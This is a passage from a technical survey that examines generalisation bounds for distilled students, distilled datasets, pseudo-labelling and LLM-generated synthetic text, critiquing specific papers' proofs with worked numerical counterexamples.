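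The problem is more direct for tabular foundation models, which take a labelled table as input and use it to predict the labels of new rows. If the row to be labelled is already in that table, the input contains its label. *Distilling Tabular Foundation Models for Structured Health Data* (2026) therefore treats cross-fitting as "a correctness requirement" rather than a setting to tune. *Pocket Foundation Models* (2026) tried 3, 5 and 10 folds on 20 datasets and found no distinguishable difference in the students' AUC.

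### Common mistakes

The denominator should be the number of independent examples on which the analyst measures the gap. Twelve passes over 20,000 inputs still give only 20,000 examples, and counting them as 240,000 would wrongly lower the limit from 0.0589 to 0.017. Likewise, ten sampled answers to each of 20,000 prompts do not make 200,000 independent examples, because answers to the same prompt are related.

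Repeated data can also harm the student. *Capability Scaling-Down Laws for LLM Compression* (2026) distilled language models with a fixed training budget. About twelve passes over a small dataset made question answering worse in students of three sizes, and the largest student's loss rose by 4.85 nats per token. With the same budget and nine times as much independent data, each student's loss fell by about 1 nat.

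The bound on a gap measured on the teacher's training data should use n, the size of that training set, not m, the number of inputs the teacher labels. If the best of 1,024 teachers labels a million fresh inputs, using m would wrongly lower the bound from 0.013 to 0.002.

When a student trains on a mixture of old and new inputs, it is easy to overlook that the teacher depends on the old ones and so can't be treated as fixed. Such mixtures are common for good reason. Stanton and colleagues compared students trained on the half of CIFAR-100 used to train the teacher, the other half, or both. The teacher's half gave higher accuracy, the other half gave closer agreement with the teacher, and using both gave the best results overall.

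With 20,000 of the teacher's training inputs and 20,000 new ones, the formula for fresh data would give a limit of 0.042 on the gap for a 200-bit student. But if the teacher outputs 1 only on its training inputs and the student always outputs 1, the true gap on the mixture is 0.5. The analyst can avoid this error by measuring disagreement only on the new inputs. The limit is then 0.0589 for any teacher, even if the student trains on all 40,000 inputs.

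**Counting the same dependence twice.** Suppose the best of 1,024 teachers is wrong on 6% of S, and a student trained on the same inputs disagrees with it on 3%. To bound the student's true error, an analyst might add to these rates 1.3 percentage points for the teacher's generalisation gap and 6.03 for the disagreement gap. This gives a bound of 16.3%, if the error rates are averages over repeated runs.

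This is valid but counts the teacher's information twice. The analyst can instead count an input as an error if the teacher is wrong or the student disagrees with the teacher. This combined loss is still 0 or 1 and depends only on the pair (T, W), so applying the theorem once bounds the gap by 0.0603. The loss averages at most 9% on S, so the student's true error is at most 15.0%.

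## The correction in dataset distillation

In dataset distillation, a student is trained on only k synthetic examples, so anything it learns about the real data has to come through them. Luo and Xu (2025), in *Utility Boundary of Dataset Distillation*, add an information term for this dependence. Let D_τ be the real dataset of n examples, called S in earlier sections, and D_s the synthetic dataset. Luo and Xu bound the difference in test risk between a model trained on D_s and one trained on D_τ. This difference is not a generalisation gap, because if both models are wrong on 30% of new data, it is zero however much either overfits.

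### The bound for one training set-up

Suppose the two models use the same architecture and optimiser and train for t steps. Luo and Xu assume that if both trained on the same data, each step would shrink the distance between their weights by a factor ρ below 1. Because the datasets differ, each step also pushes the weights apart by at most aG. Here G is the largest difference between the two datasets' average gradients at any setting of the weights, and a depends on the learning rate and optimiser. If the weights start a distance δ apart, and moving them by one unit changes the test risk by at most c, then

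|L_μ(W_s) − L_μ(W_τ)| ≤ cρᵗδ + acG/(1 − ρ),

where W_s is the model trained on D_s and W_τ the one trained on D_τ.

The first term, the optimisation term, soon vanishes. With ρ = 0.9, it falls to about 0.003% of its starting value after 100 steps. The second term shows that, with the same ρ, the pushes add up to at most ten times the size of a single push.

Luo and Xu then replace G with two quantities:

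- a matching term Δ*, the smallest mismatch with the real distribution that any k examples could achieve;
- a sampling term of order 1/√k + 1/√n.

They also add a term for the finite test set. When training is long and the real and test datasets are large, the bound reduces to their scaling law, a floor proportional to Δ* plus a term of order 1/√k, where k is the number of synthetic examples. If the floor is 0.05 and the other term is 0.5/√k, reaching a difference of 0.10 takes 100 synthetic examples, but reaching 0.06 takes 2,500. The law offers an explanation for why accuracy stops improving as distilled datasets grow.

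The floor is not strictly constant, because Δ* is the smallest mismatch achievable with k examples and can fall as k grows. The proof also has a gap: it requires the mismatch of the synthetic data actually used but substitutes Δ*, so the resulting limit would be the same for k blank images. A later theorem in the paper avoids this by using the matching loss that the distillation method reaches.

The shrinking assumption is also strong. Luo and Xu base it on the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which requires the gradient to be large wherever the loss is far from its minimum but allows many equally good minima. For a model with weights x and y, the loss x² satisfies the condition, but training never changes y, so two models that start with different values of y never get closer in y. Luo and Xu acknowledge that their theory may not hold when training is highly non-convex.

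### Covering many training set-ups

People may train on a distilled dataset with a different optimiser, architecture or form of data augmentation from the one used to create it. Luo and Xu measure the distance between two such set-ups by how differently they update the same weights on the real data. They then count the groups, N, needed to cover all the set-ups, where every member of a group is within a fixed distance of the group's centre.

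Under the coverage law, the worst difference in test risk across the set-ups is at most a floor plus a term of order √(log N/k), where k is the number of synthetic examples. The logarithm appears because the sampling error must be small for all N groups at once. To keep this term fixed, k must grow in proportion to log N, so going from 10 groups to 100 doubles the number of examples needed. The distance is hard to apply across architectures because they usually have different sets of weights.

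Luo and Xu also claim a matching lower limit, which would mean that no distillation method could do better. But their proof relies on an inequality that only limits how large the mismatch is likely to be, so it cannot establish a minimum. For example, if the real dataset contains 1,000 copies of each of ten images and the synthetic dataset keeps one copy of each, the average gradients are identical. Two models with the same starting weights then stay identical in every set-up, so the true difference is zero, which contradicts the claimed positive lower limit.

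### The information penalty

When D_s is built from D_τ, Luo and Xu add a penalty of order √(I(D_s;D_τ)/k) to both laws. The penalty comes from the difference between two lemmas in their appendix.

Lemma C.4 assumes that D_s and D_τ are independent samples. It treats the k synthetic examples as independent draws from a distribution μ_s, and splits the gradient mismatch into three parts:

- the synthetic average against its expected value under μ_s, of order 1/√k;
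- μ_s against the real distribution μ;
- the real average against its expected value under μ, of order 1/√n.

Lemma C.6 allows D_s to depend on D_τ. It keeps the other terms, with slightly larger constants, and adds

C√((I(D_s;D_τ) + log(8/β))/k),

where β is the allowed failure probability and C is √2 times the largest possible gradient. The denominator is k because the penalty applies to the first part, which is an average over k synthetic examples.

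However, that part involves only D_s and its own distribution, so its size cannot depend on how D_s is related to D_τ. The proof of Lemma C.4 bounds the first and third parts separately and never uses the independence of the two datasets. It does need the synthetic examples to be independent of one another, which they usually aren't, because distillation methods usually adjust them jointly.

To illustrate the difference, suppose each real example is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the aim is to match the real distribution's average, which is zero. One synthetic dataset consists of the first k real examples, and another of k copies of the first. The table compares them for k = 1,000.

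| Synthetic dataset | I(D_s;D_τ) in nats | √(I(D_s;D_τ)/k) | Average distance of its mean from zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 1,000 real examples | 693 | 0.83 | 0.025 |
| 1,000 copies of one real example | 0.693 | 0.026 | 1 |

The penalty is small for the dataset of copies, which is badly wrong, and large for the dataset that needs no correction. When n is very large, Lemma C.6 bounds the mismatch of the copies at about 0.3 with 95% confidence, but the true mismatch is close to 1. The lemma therefore fails when synthetic examples depend on one another, and when they are independent, Lemma C.4 is enough without a penalty.

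The same reasoning applies to a generator that is trained on D_τ and then draws k images independently. The analyst can treat the generator as fixed, like the teacher that labels fresh inputs. The average over the k images is then within order 1/√k of the generator's average. The generator may still match the real distribution poorly, but the matching term accounts for that error.

### The high-probability claim

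Luo and Xu state the penalty as a high-probability result and cite "theorem 7" of Bu and colleagues' paper, but that paper contains only two theorems, and both concern expected values. They also cite a theorem by Xu and Raginsky, which likewise bounds only the average gap.

The form of the penalty is also too optimistic. It adds log(1/β) to the mutual information, whereas a guarantee based on average information generally needs a term of I/β, as explained earlier. With 50 nats of mutual information and β = 0.05, the first expression equals 53 nats and the second equals 1,000.

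The appendix also gives a version for expected values, with a penalty proportional to I(D_s;D_τ)/k and no square root. Luo and Xu attribute this version to Xu and Raginsky and to Russo and Zou, but the bounds in those papers have a square root. Removing the square root is not safe in general. For the best of 1,000 coin flippers, increasing the number of labelled examples from 100 to 10,000 divides the information per example by 100, but divides the gap by only about 10.

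### A correction that divides by n

The inequality at the start of this section compares two given datasets. It holds for any pair under the assumptions about training, so it needs no sampling or information term. G is hard to calculate because it is a maximum over all possible weights, but the objectives used in distillation can bound it. Luo and Xu derive such bounds for methods that match gradients, features or training trajectories.

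The dependence correction answers a different question, which is how far a student's error on the real dataset D_τ can fall below its error on new data. If the student trains only on D_s, its information about D_τ is at most I(D_s;D_τ), so its expected gap on D_τ is at most

√(2σ²I(D_s;D_τ)/n).

The denominator is n because the analyst measures the gap on the real examples, so the synthetic ones can depend on one another in any way.

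### Whether the terms shrink as k grows

Even if valid, Luo and Xu's penalty would preserve their 1/√k law only if the total information stayed bounded as k grew. If each synthetic example adds a fixed b nats, then I(D_s;D_τ) = bk and the penalty is √b for every k.

Storage size gives one upper bound on b. A 32×32 colour image has 3,072 pixel values of 8 bits each, or 24,576 bits (about 17,000 nats). With 32-bit pixel values, the bound is four times as large. The table shows both terms for n = 50,000 and 0–1 loss, without the constants in Luo and Xu's penalty.

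| Information in D_s | √(I/k), k = 10 | √(I/k), k = 1,000 | Limit on gap, k = 10 | Limit on gap, k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 nats in total | 0.71 | 0.071 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| 0.1 nats per image | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.003 | 0.032 |
| 17,000 nats per image | 130 | 130 | 1.3 | 13 |

If each image carries a fixed amount of information, the penalty stays constant as k grows, but the limit on the gap rises. This is reasonable because a larger synthetic dataset can preserve more of the details specific to the real sample. At the storage ceiling, six images are enough to make this limit vacuous.

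The ceiling is only an upper bound, because an image of pure random noise can use all 24,576 bits and carry no information about D_τ. If distillation starts from random pixels and changes them only slightly, much of what the final images store may still be noise. But if the starting pixels are known and the rest of the procedure is deterministic, the final images vary only because of D_τ, so all their entropy is information about it.

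Some methods keep the total bounded. If a team prepares 1,000 synthetic datasets without looking at D_τ and then uses D_τ to choose one, the choice reveals at most 6.9 nats about D_τ, however many images each dataset contains. A distillation method that is 0.1-differentially private with respect to D_τ reveals at most 62.5 nats when n = 50,000, for any k. The total can also never exceed the entropy of D_τ, but this bound rarely helps when k is much smaller than n.

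### Counting the information in a network's outputs

Some distillation methods do not use the real images while they optimise the synthetic ones. They first train a network on D_τ. They then adjust each synthetic image until the network assigns it the intended class, and until the averages and variances inside the network match those recorded during training. For methods of this kind, Cui, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *FADRM*, state that

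I(D_s;D_τ) ≤ k·H(f),

where H(f) is the largest entropy of the network's output for any single real input. They interpret it as a measure of how unsure the network is, so a very confident network has a low H(f). With the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, H(f) is at most 6.9 nats, which gives 69,000 nats for 10,000 synthetic images. But this ceiling grows in proportion to k, so it does not make Luo and Xu's penalty shrink.

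The data-processing inequality gives an upper bound without the factor k. The images depend on the real data only through the trained network, so I(D_s;D_τ) is at most the entropy of that network, including its recorded averages and variances. This entropy measures how unpredictable the trained network is before anyone sees the data. It is sometimes written H(f), which is also the notation for a different quantity, how unsure the network is about one image.

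The network's entropy does not grow with k, but the upper limit set by its storage can be very large. A ResNet-18 has about 11.7 million weights, which at 32 bits each can hold 260 million nats. Dividing by k = 10,000 and taking the square root gives 161. The formula k·H(f) gives a smaller value than the storage limit until k reaches about 38 million.

Substituting that smaller number is unsafe because a confident network can still reveal information about its training data. Suppose D_τ is equally likely to contain only dark photographs or only bright ones, and the network is almost certain of every label in both cases. H(f) is then close to zero. But the network's recorded averages depend on whether the photographs were dark or bright, and so will the synthetic images that match them. Those images therefore reveal which kind of photograph D_τ contains, which amounts to 0.693 nats of information.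 Using the figure of 69,000 nats would give a bound of 0.16 on a student's gap for ImageNet's 1.28 million training images, but that bound would have no valid basis.

Cui and colleagues' method adds a second route for real data to reach the synthetic images. It starts from patches of real images and mixes them back in at intervals, because optimising against the network alone gradually loses detail. With synthetic data equal to 0.8% of ImageNet, a ResNet-18 student reached 47.7% accuracy. But the network no longer accounts for all the information that the synthetic images contain about the real data. As with a student that reuses its teacher's inputs, the analyst has to add I(D_s;D_τ|f), the information that the patches contribute beyond what the network f carries.

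### The experiments

Luo and Xu tested their laws on four image collections: MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNette, a small subset of ImageNet. They distilled each one using a convolutional network and ordinary SGD, with methods that match gradients, features or trajectories. On ImageNette they also used a diffusion-based method. They trained one model on the synthetic data and another on the real data, and recorded the absolute difference between their test risks for ten values of k from 2 to 200.

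For the scaling law, they plotted this difference against 1/√k. For the coverage law, they also trained with other architectures, optimisers and augmentation settings, and plotted the difference against √(log M/k), where the number of set-ups, M, replaces the number of groups, N. The table shows R², the share of the variation that a straight line explains.

| Dataset | R² for the scaling law | R² for the coverage law |
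|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.90–0.99, excluding trajectory matching | 0.80–0.92 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.86–0.96 | about 0.66–0.70 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.73–0.97 | from below 0.45 to 0.74 |
| ImageNette | 0.87–0.92 | not reported |

The results show that larger synthetic datasets usually bring the two models closer together, with diminishing returns, but they are weaker evidence for the exact rate. Over these ten values of k, a difference that fell exactly as 1/k^(1/4) would give an R² of 0.97 when plotted against 1/√k, and one that fell as 1/k would give 0.93. The coverage plots vary k and M together, so some of their fit may come from k alone.

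None of the experiments estimates I(D_s;D_τ), and one cannot infer it from the plots. For example, if the synthetic dataset were simply the first k real examples, the two models would also become closer as k grew, even though I(D_s;D_τ) would increase in proportion to k.

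## Comparing the student's training process with the teacher's

The mutual-information theorem compares the joint distribution of a model and its training data with the distribution they would have if they were independent. *On the Generalization of Knowledge Distillation*, by Li and He, instead compares the student's training process with the teacher's. If the teacher has a small generalisation gap and the two processes are similar, the student's gap should be small too. The resulting bound is correct, but for most students it is either infinite or unknown.

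### The bound

The teacher T learns from the original data S. It then relabels the inputs in S to make S′, and the student W learns from S′. Li and He define the distillation divergence as

K = D(P_student ‖ P_teacher),

where P_student is the joint distribution of S′ and W, and P_teacher is that of S and T.

For any model w and dataset s, let h(w, s) = L_μ(w) − L_s(w). The teacher's gap is the average of h(T, S), and the student's is the average of h(W, S′). Applying the Donsker–Varadhan inequality to λh, and assuming that h(T, S) is σ-sub-Gaussian, gives

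K ≥ λ·gap(student) − λ·gap(teacher) − λ²σ²/2.

With the best λ, which is √(2K)/σ, this becomes

gap(student) ≤ gap(teacher) + σ√(2K).

Xu and Raginsky's theorem follows from the same inequality when the reference is the independent pair. K then becomes I(S;W), the reference gap is zero, and σ is divided by √n. In Li and He's bound, n appears only through σ, which measures how much the teacher's gap varies across datasets.

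To find σ, Li and He assume that the teacher has uniform stability β (written γ earlier). Replacing one training example then changes the population risk by at most β, and the empirical risk by at most β + (b − a)/n for a loss between a and b. McDiarmid's inequality, which applies to functions that no single example can change much, gives

σ² = (n/4)(2β + (b − a)/n)².

For n = 10,000, β = 1/n and a loss between 0 and 1, σ is 0.015.

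| K, or I(S;W), in nats | Added to the teacher's gap | Basic mutual-information bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.067 | 0.022 |
| 100 | 0.21 | 0.071 |
| 1,000 | 0.67 | 0.22 |

Each nat of K therefore raises the bound by more than a nat of mutual information does, and the bound is vacuous once K reaches about 2,200. The teacher also has to be very stable, because with β = 1/√n, σ is about 1 and even K = 10 adds 4.5 to the bound.

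### Dataset shift and algorithm shift

The chain rule splits K into two parts. Dataset shift is the KL divergence of the relabelled data S′ from the real data S. Algorithm shift is the average divergence between the models that the student's and the teacher's training methods would produce from the same relabelled dataset.

Dataset shift can be large even when the teacher is excellent. Suppose random errors flip 10% of the labels in a two-class problem, both in S and in new data, and the teacher and student are the same fixed rule, which always gives the correct label. Algorithm shift is zero, but each correct label has probability 0.9 in the real data, so each example adds log(1/0.9), or 0.105 nats, to the dataset shift. For n = 10,000, K is 1,054 nats. This teacher ignores its data, so β = 0, σ = 0.005 and its gap is zero. The bound on the student's gap is 0.23 however large n is, because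 K grows in proportion to n.

The student's gap in this example is 0.1, although the student cannot have overfitted. Li and He define the gap as the student's risk on real labels minus its loss on the teacher's labels. For 0–1 loss, this equals

(true error − disagreement with the teacher on new inputs) + disagreement gap.

Here the first part is 0.1 and the second is zero. The definition is still useful because adding a bound on this gap to the student's training loss gives a bound on its true error. But the gap combines the effects of label errors and overfitting. It can also be negative. If the teacher is wrong on 5% of inputs and the student is always right, the gap is −0.05.

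### When K is infinite

The stability formula for σ assumes a deterministic teacher, which always produces the same model from the same dataset. Under this assumption, the algorithm shift K is infinite for almost any student, because it is finite only if the student is exactly the model that the teacher's training method would produce from S′.

If the teacher fits all its training labels and passes on hard labels, S′ is the same as S, so the student has to reproduce the teacher exactly. A smaller network can rarely do this. Even in self-distillation, where the student and teacher have the same architecture, *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that the two never agreed on all test inputs.

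Soft labels make the dataset shift infinite as well if real labels are always 0 or 1, because a real dataset then never contains a label such as 0.93. Regression has a similar problem because a linear teacher's predictions fit a linear function exactly, which noisy real labels almost never do when there are more examples than weights.

Adding noise to both models can keep the algorithm shift finite. Suppose the teacher's and student's training methods give weights 0.1 apart on the same data, and each adds normal noise with standard deviation 0.05 to every weight. The algorithm shift is then 0.1²/(2 × 0.05²), or 2 nats. If the teacher is equally stable for every draw of the noise, σ stays at about 0.015, and with no dataset shift the bound adds only 0.03 to the teacher's gap. For this to work, the noise must do little harm to accuracy, and the student must have the same set of weights as the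 teacher, which most students do not because they are smaller.

A large K does not show that a student generalises badly. With deterministic training, K would usually be infinite for the students that Xie and colleagues analyse, yet distillation does not change their generalisation gap, measured against the true labels.

A student can also improve without imitating its teacher more closely. *Student Capacity Moderates Knowledge Distillation Effectiveness* (2026) compared four pairs of ResNet image classifiers on CIFAR-10. Agreement between teacher and student was about the same in every pair, but only the ResNet-34 students improved significantly, and only when they learned to match the teacher's internal features. *Theoretical Characterization of Generalization in Knowledge Distillation* calculates the excess risk of linear students directly and finds that a teacher from a substantially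 different domain can still help a student generalise better than it would alone.

### The linear Gaussian case

Li and He bound K for linear regression with Gaussian noise. The teacher draws its weights at random from a Gibbs distribution, and its labels include the same amount of noise as the real ones, which keeps K finite. The student uses a low-rank approximation of the teacher's weights, chosen to preserve its predictions on the training inputs, and adds Gaussian noise. The limit on K is the sum of four terms:

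- **Teacher error:** the squared error of the teacher's predictions on the training inputs, divided by twice the noise variance. It includes both bias and random variation.
- **Student capacity:** mainly the squared change in predictions caused by the low-rank approximation, summed over all n examples.
- **Covariance mismatch:** the difference between the random variation in the student's weights and in the teacher's. It is zero if their covariances match.
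- **Posterior spread:** the variation of the teacher's weights around their average.

The capacity term grows with n. Suppose the mean squared change in predictions from the low-rank approximation is 1% of the noise variance, and the Gibbs distribution has an inverse temperature of 1, which gives the ordinary Bayesian posterior. The term is then 0.01n, or 100 nats for n = 10,000. With σ = 1.5/√n, as in the bounded-loss example, it adds at least 0.21 to the bound for any n. Li and He accept this constant minimum and describe the bound as non-vacuous. But the bound cannot show that the student's generalisation gap shrinks with more data, even though a low-rank student may overfit less than its teacher.

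Li and He's formula for the spread term simplifies to the number of weights in the teacher, for any amount of data. The term therefore doesn't fall as more data narrows the teacher's distribution, although they also suggest that it does. A teacher with 100 inputs and 10 outputs has 1,000 weights, so this term alone contributes 1,000 nats. At σ = 0.015, that adds 0.67.

The derivation has a more serious problem. Algorithm shift should compare the student with what the teacher's training method would produce from the relabelled data, but the appendix compares the student with the teacher's distribution given the original data. The table shows the effect when the student has no rank limit and the same covariance as the teacher, and the prior has little influence.

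| Teacher's inverse temperature | Li and He's limit on K, nats per weight | Exact K, nats per weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.5 | 48 |

As the inverse temperature rises, the teacher becomes closer to deterministic, so K should tend to infinity, but the stated upper bound falls towards 1.5 nats per weight. The four terms still indicate what might make the two processes differ, but their sum is not a valid upper bound on K in general. The main theorem does not depend on this calculation.

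### The lower bound

Li and He also limit how far the student's gap can fall below the teacher's. They use the (η, c)-central condition, which Wu and colleagues apply mainly to excess loss, and apply it to the teacher's gap. It requires

log E[exp(−ηh(T, S))] ≤ −cη·gap(teacher).

Roughly, the teacher's gap must rarely be far below its average. Applying Donsker–Varadhan to −ηh gives

gap(student) ≥ c·gap(teacher) − K/η.

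So if a teacher overfits badly, a student can do much better only if its training process is different enough from the teacher's. For example, suppose a teacher has an average gap of 0.1 and we know from another argument that σ = 0.015. The student could then halve the gap only if K were at least 5.6 nats.

When h(T, S) is sub-Gaussian, choosing the best η gives a lower bound of gap(teacher) − σ√(2K). Using a negative λ in the proof of the upper bound gives the same result, so the central condition adds nothing in the sub-Gaussian case.

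The result is also uninformative for most stable teachers. If a teacher is uniformly stable with β = 1/n and n = 10,000, its expected gap is at most 0.0001. With σ = 0.015, the lower bound is then negative whenever K exceeds about 0.00002 nats. The bound would be more informative for a teacher with a large gap that varies little between datasets, but the stability formula cannot give a small σ for such a teacher.

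### Flatness

Another version of the upper bound takes account of how the loss changes around the teacher's weights. Li and He define sharpness as the average rise in loss when the weights move by a random amount of length at most ρ. Under further assumptions about smoothness and stability, they prove

gap(student) ≤ gap(teacher) + sharpness + (σ₁ + σ₂)√(2K).

Here the sharpness term is the teacher's expected sharpness on new data. The constants σ₁ and σ₂ describe how much the gap of the shifted teacher and its sharpness on the training data, respectively, vary between datasets. The new bound may improve on the original because σ₁ depends on how steep the loss is near the teacher, while the corresponding constant in the original bound depends on the steepest slope anywhere. If the loss is less steep near the teacher, the new bound is smaller for every ρ below some cut-off.

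Suppose n = 10,000, K = 10 and the loss lies between 0 and 1. Suppose also that replacing one example moves the teacher's weights by at most 1/n, and that the loss has a maximum slope of 10 overall and 1 at the teacher's weights, with curvature of at most 1. The original bound then adds 0.47 to the teacher's gap. The new bound adds 0.083 at ρ = 0.1 and remains smaller than the original up to ρ = 0.78.

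However, every added term in Li and He's formulas grows with ρ, so the bound is smallest when ρ is as small as the proof allows. The added amount then approaches 0.067, and the sharpness term almost disappears. The improvement comes from the gentler slope at the teacher, so the result does not show that measuring sharpness over a wider neighbourhood tightens the bound.

The flatness result also assumes a deterministic teacher, so K is usually infinite. Li and He report no experiments and leave it to future work to test whether K tracks real generalisation gaps. By contrast, Peng and colleagues calculated their flatness-based bound for trained image classifiers.

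### Bounding the teacher through a simple student

*Generalization bounds via distillation*, by Hsu and colleagues, bounds a complex teacher's error using a simpler student that makes similar predictions. The two training processes can be completely different, because only the finished models' predictions need to be close.

The proof starts from the fact that a classifier can make a mistake only if it gives the correct class a probability of at most one half. Its error rate is therefore at most twice the average probability it gives to wrong classes. Replacing the teacher's probabilities with the student's adds at most twice the average distance between their outputs. Hsu and colleagues then bound the average probability the student gives to wrong classes, using its training data and the low complexity of its function class.

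The distance between the models is measured on augmented data, so the bound must allow for kinds of real input that augmentation rarely produces. Half the augmented inputs are uniformly random and half are noisy copies of training inputs. With enough data, this allowance multiplies the distance term by about four.

Hsu and colleagues tested the idea on small ResNets with error rates of 0.8% on MNIST and 6.7% on CIFAR-10. Standard bounds on the generalisation gap were around 10¹⁵. Distillation into simpler networks reduced them by a factor of about 10¹⁰ with little change in test error, but they remained far above 1. Distillation also made the bounds less sensitive to irrelevant features such as network width.

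In *Bound to Disagree*, Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026) note that the bound of Hsu and colleagues also contains constants that nobody can compute. They replace it with a simpler bound on the target network's error, which adds the true error of a simple substitute to the rate at which the substitute and the target disagree. They use an existing generalisation bound to limit the substitute's error, and unlabelled inputs held out from training to limit the disagreement. The table shows some of the resulting limits on the target's error.

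| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Target's test error | 0.5% | 5.8% |
| Limit using a substitute trained on a random subset | 1.8% | 17.4% |
| Limit using a random network with a PAC-Bayesian bound | 4.8% | 28.1% |
| Limit using a compressed network | 3.5% | 35.1% |

The random-subset method gives the lowest bounds because the labelled examples left out of the subset act as a test set for the substitute. They cannot be used to test the target, which has already trained on them.

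Bazinet and colleagues also used distillation to train compressed substitutes for two language models that classify Amazon reviews. The maximum possible loss was 0.18. For DistilBERT, the test loss was 0.012 and the bound was 0.059. For GPT-2, the test loss was 0.010 but the bound was 0.152, because its substitute was a less accurate copy.

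## Pseudo-labels, synthetic text and weak teachers

Models often learn from labels or text that another model produced, though this is not always called distillation. The teacher may be an earlier version of the same model, a language model that writes training examples, a model weaker than its student, or a chain of earlier models. The published bounds for these four settings use different measures of dependence, and few are reported with a numerical value.

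| Setting | Measure of dependence | Data on which the gap is measured | Is it computed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated self-labelling | Information about each example, plus a term for wrong labels | Labelled and self-labelled examples | The exact gap is, for a simple mixture of two classes |
| Synthetic text | The student's information about the text | The synthetic text | No |
| Weak teacher | The student's information about its inputs | The student's inputs, with the teacher's labels | No |
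| Repeated training on generated data | Stability instead of information | A mix of real and generated data | An upper limit is, for a simplified transformer |

### Repeated self-labelling

He, Yan and Tan (2022) analyse self-training in *Information-Theoretic Characterization of the Generalization Error for Iterative Semi-Supervised Learning*. The first model trains on n labelled examples. In each later round, the latest model labels a fresh batch of m unlabelled examples, and a new model trains on these "pseudo-labels", with or without the original labelled data.

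Because each batch is fresh, the bound needs no correction for dependence between the batch and the model that labels it. But the generalisation gap compares the loss on pseudo-labels with the expected loss on true labels, so the bound needs a term for the mismatch between them. For a σ-sub-Gaussian loss, each pseudo-labelled example contributes at most √(2σ²(I + D)) to the average, where I is the mutual information between the new model and that example, given the earlier models, and D is the KL divergence of the pseudo-labelled data distribution from the correctly labelled one.

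More data can reduce I to zero, but not D. If some of the true labels are random errors, D stays above zero even for a labeller that always picks the most likely class, as does dataset shift in Li and He's bound.

For logarithmic loss, He and colleagues replace the bound with an exact formula and work it out for two equally common classes. Inputs in one class are normally distributed around a point μ at distance 1 from the origin, and those in the other around −μ, both with standard deviation τ in each of d directions. The model W is an estimate of μ and labels each input according to its side of a boundary through the origin.

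With labelled data alone, the gap is d/n, however much the classes overlap. After a round of self-labelling with unlimited unlabelled data, their formula reduces to the average of

(‖W‖² − W·μ)/τ².

Because the classes overlap, some inputs fall on the wrong side of the boundary. The labeller assigns them to the class they resemble, so the two pseudo-labelled classes are further apart than the real ones, and W ends up too far from the origin. The table shows the effect for d = 2 and n = 10 when the labeller uses the best possible boundary.

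| Spread τ | Inputs on the wrong side | Length of W (true value 1) | Gap from labelled data alone | Gap after self-labelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 5% | 1.02 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 16% | 1.17 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 37% | 2.53 | 0.20 | 0.43 |

In simulations with 1,000 unlabelled examples per round, the gap for τ = 0.6 fell sharply in the first round and then levelled off, but for τ = 3 it rose. He et al. attribute the rise to a poor first model that labels inaccurately. A poor first model does widen the gap, but the gap would more than double even with a perfect boundary (last row of the table).

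The same calculation explains why, at τ = 0.6, labelled data alone gave the smaller gap once n exceeded about 30, which the paper leaves unexplained. Self-labelling leaves a gap of about 0.068 however large n is, while 2/n drops below that value at n = 30.

A penalty of (λ/2)‖W‖² on large weights divides the gap by 1 + τ²λ. For τ = 3, setting λ = 0.17 shrinks W back to its correct length and reduces the gap from 0.43 to 0.17. A stronger penalty would reduce the gap further but make W too short.

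He and colleagues then trained small ResNets on pairs of classes from CIFAR-10, using 500 labelled and 9,500 unlabelled images over 50 rounds. For horses and ships, which are easy to tell apart, the gap in logarithmic loss settled at about 0.25 after five rounds. For cars and trucks, it settled at about 0.45. On all ten MNIST digits, with 1,000 labelled images, the gap took about 20 rounds to reach 0.25.

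For cats and dogs, the gap rose even though test accuracy improved. This is possible because accuracy depends only on which class gets the higher probability, while the loss also depends on how high that probability is. Penalising large weights limited the rise and improved accuracy by 0.6%. These experiments measured the gap directly and did not estimate the information terms, so they support the pattern the theory predicts but not its numerical values.

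Later in 2022, He, Aminian and colleagues (2022), in *How Does Pseudo-Labeling Affect the Generalization Error of the Semi-Supervised Gibbs Algorithm?*, studied a model that samples its weights from a Gibbs distribution. They measure the gap only on the labelled data S, which can reach the model both directly and through the pseudo-labelled data Ŝ. For a loss between 0 and 1, the gap differs from a term for what the model reveals about S beyond Ŝ by at most

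(1 + η)√(I(Ŝ;S)/2),

where η is the weight on the pseudo-labelled loss relative to the labelled loss. This is a kind of dependence correction, and it vanishes if the pseudo-labels are independent of S. But it does not shrink with n. With η = 1, it reaches 1 when I(Ŝ;S) is only 0.5 nats, less than the information in one coin flip. It therefore gives a reason to prefer pseudo-labels that depend less on S, but rarely a useful limit.

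The paper also states that the gap is zero if the model trains only on the pseudo-labelled data, which is not true in general. If the best of our 1,000 coin flippers supplies the pseudo-labels and the student copies it, the gap on the original 100 labels is still 0.16. The mistake comes from letting η tend to infinity. One factor in the exact formula then tends to zero, but 1 + η grows, so their product need not tend to zero.

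In a mean-estimation example, adding pseudo-labelled data reduced the generalisation gap until it levelled off at a higher value than if every example had had a true label. The difference depended on the covariance between the labelled and pseudo-labelled data.

### Synthetic text for language models

Developers often make training text by putting a few real examples in a prompt and asking a language model to write similar ones. In *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of Synthetic Data in LLM Post-Training*, Gan and Liu (2024) give a two-part bound on the difference between a student's expected loss on the real task and its average loss on a set S′ of m synthetic examples.

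The first part measures the mismatch between distributions using total variation distance, the largest difference in the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. It adds the distance from the real task to the generator's unprompted output and the distance from that output to the synthetic text. This sum can make the bound useless even when the synthetic text matches the task exactly. Suppose a prompt gets a general-purpose generator to write perfect medical notes, which it almost never writes unprompted. Both distances are then close to 1, so for a loss between 0 and 1 the first part is close to 2. Comparing the task directly with the synthetic text would avoid this.

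The second part is the basic mutual-information bound with I(S′;W)/m, multiplied by a factor that shrinks as the student gets deeper. That factor depends on every layer losing information at some minimum rate, which Gan and Liu say is hard to measure. Because the gap is on the synthetic text, the bound does not cover a student's score on the real examples in the prompts. Covering that score requires the same correction as in dataset distillation.

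To limit I(S′;W), Gan and Liu treat the generated text as the sum of a part determined by a prompt factor P and a part determined by a generator factor G. Their limit is

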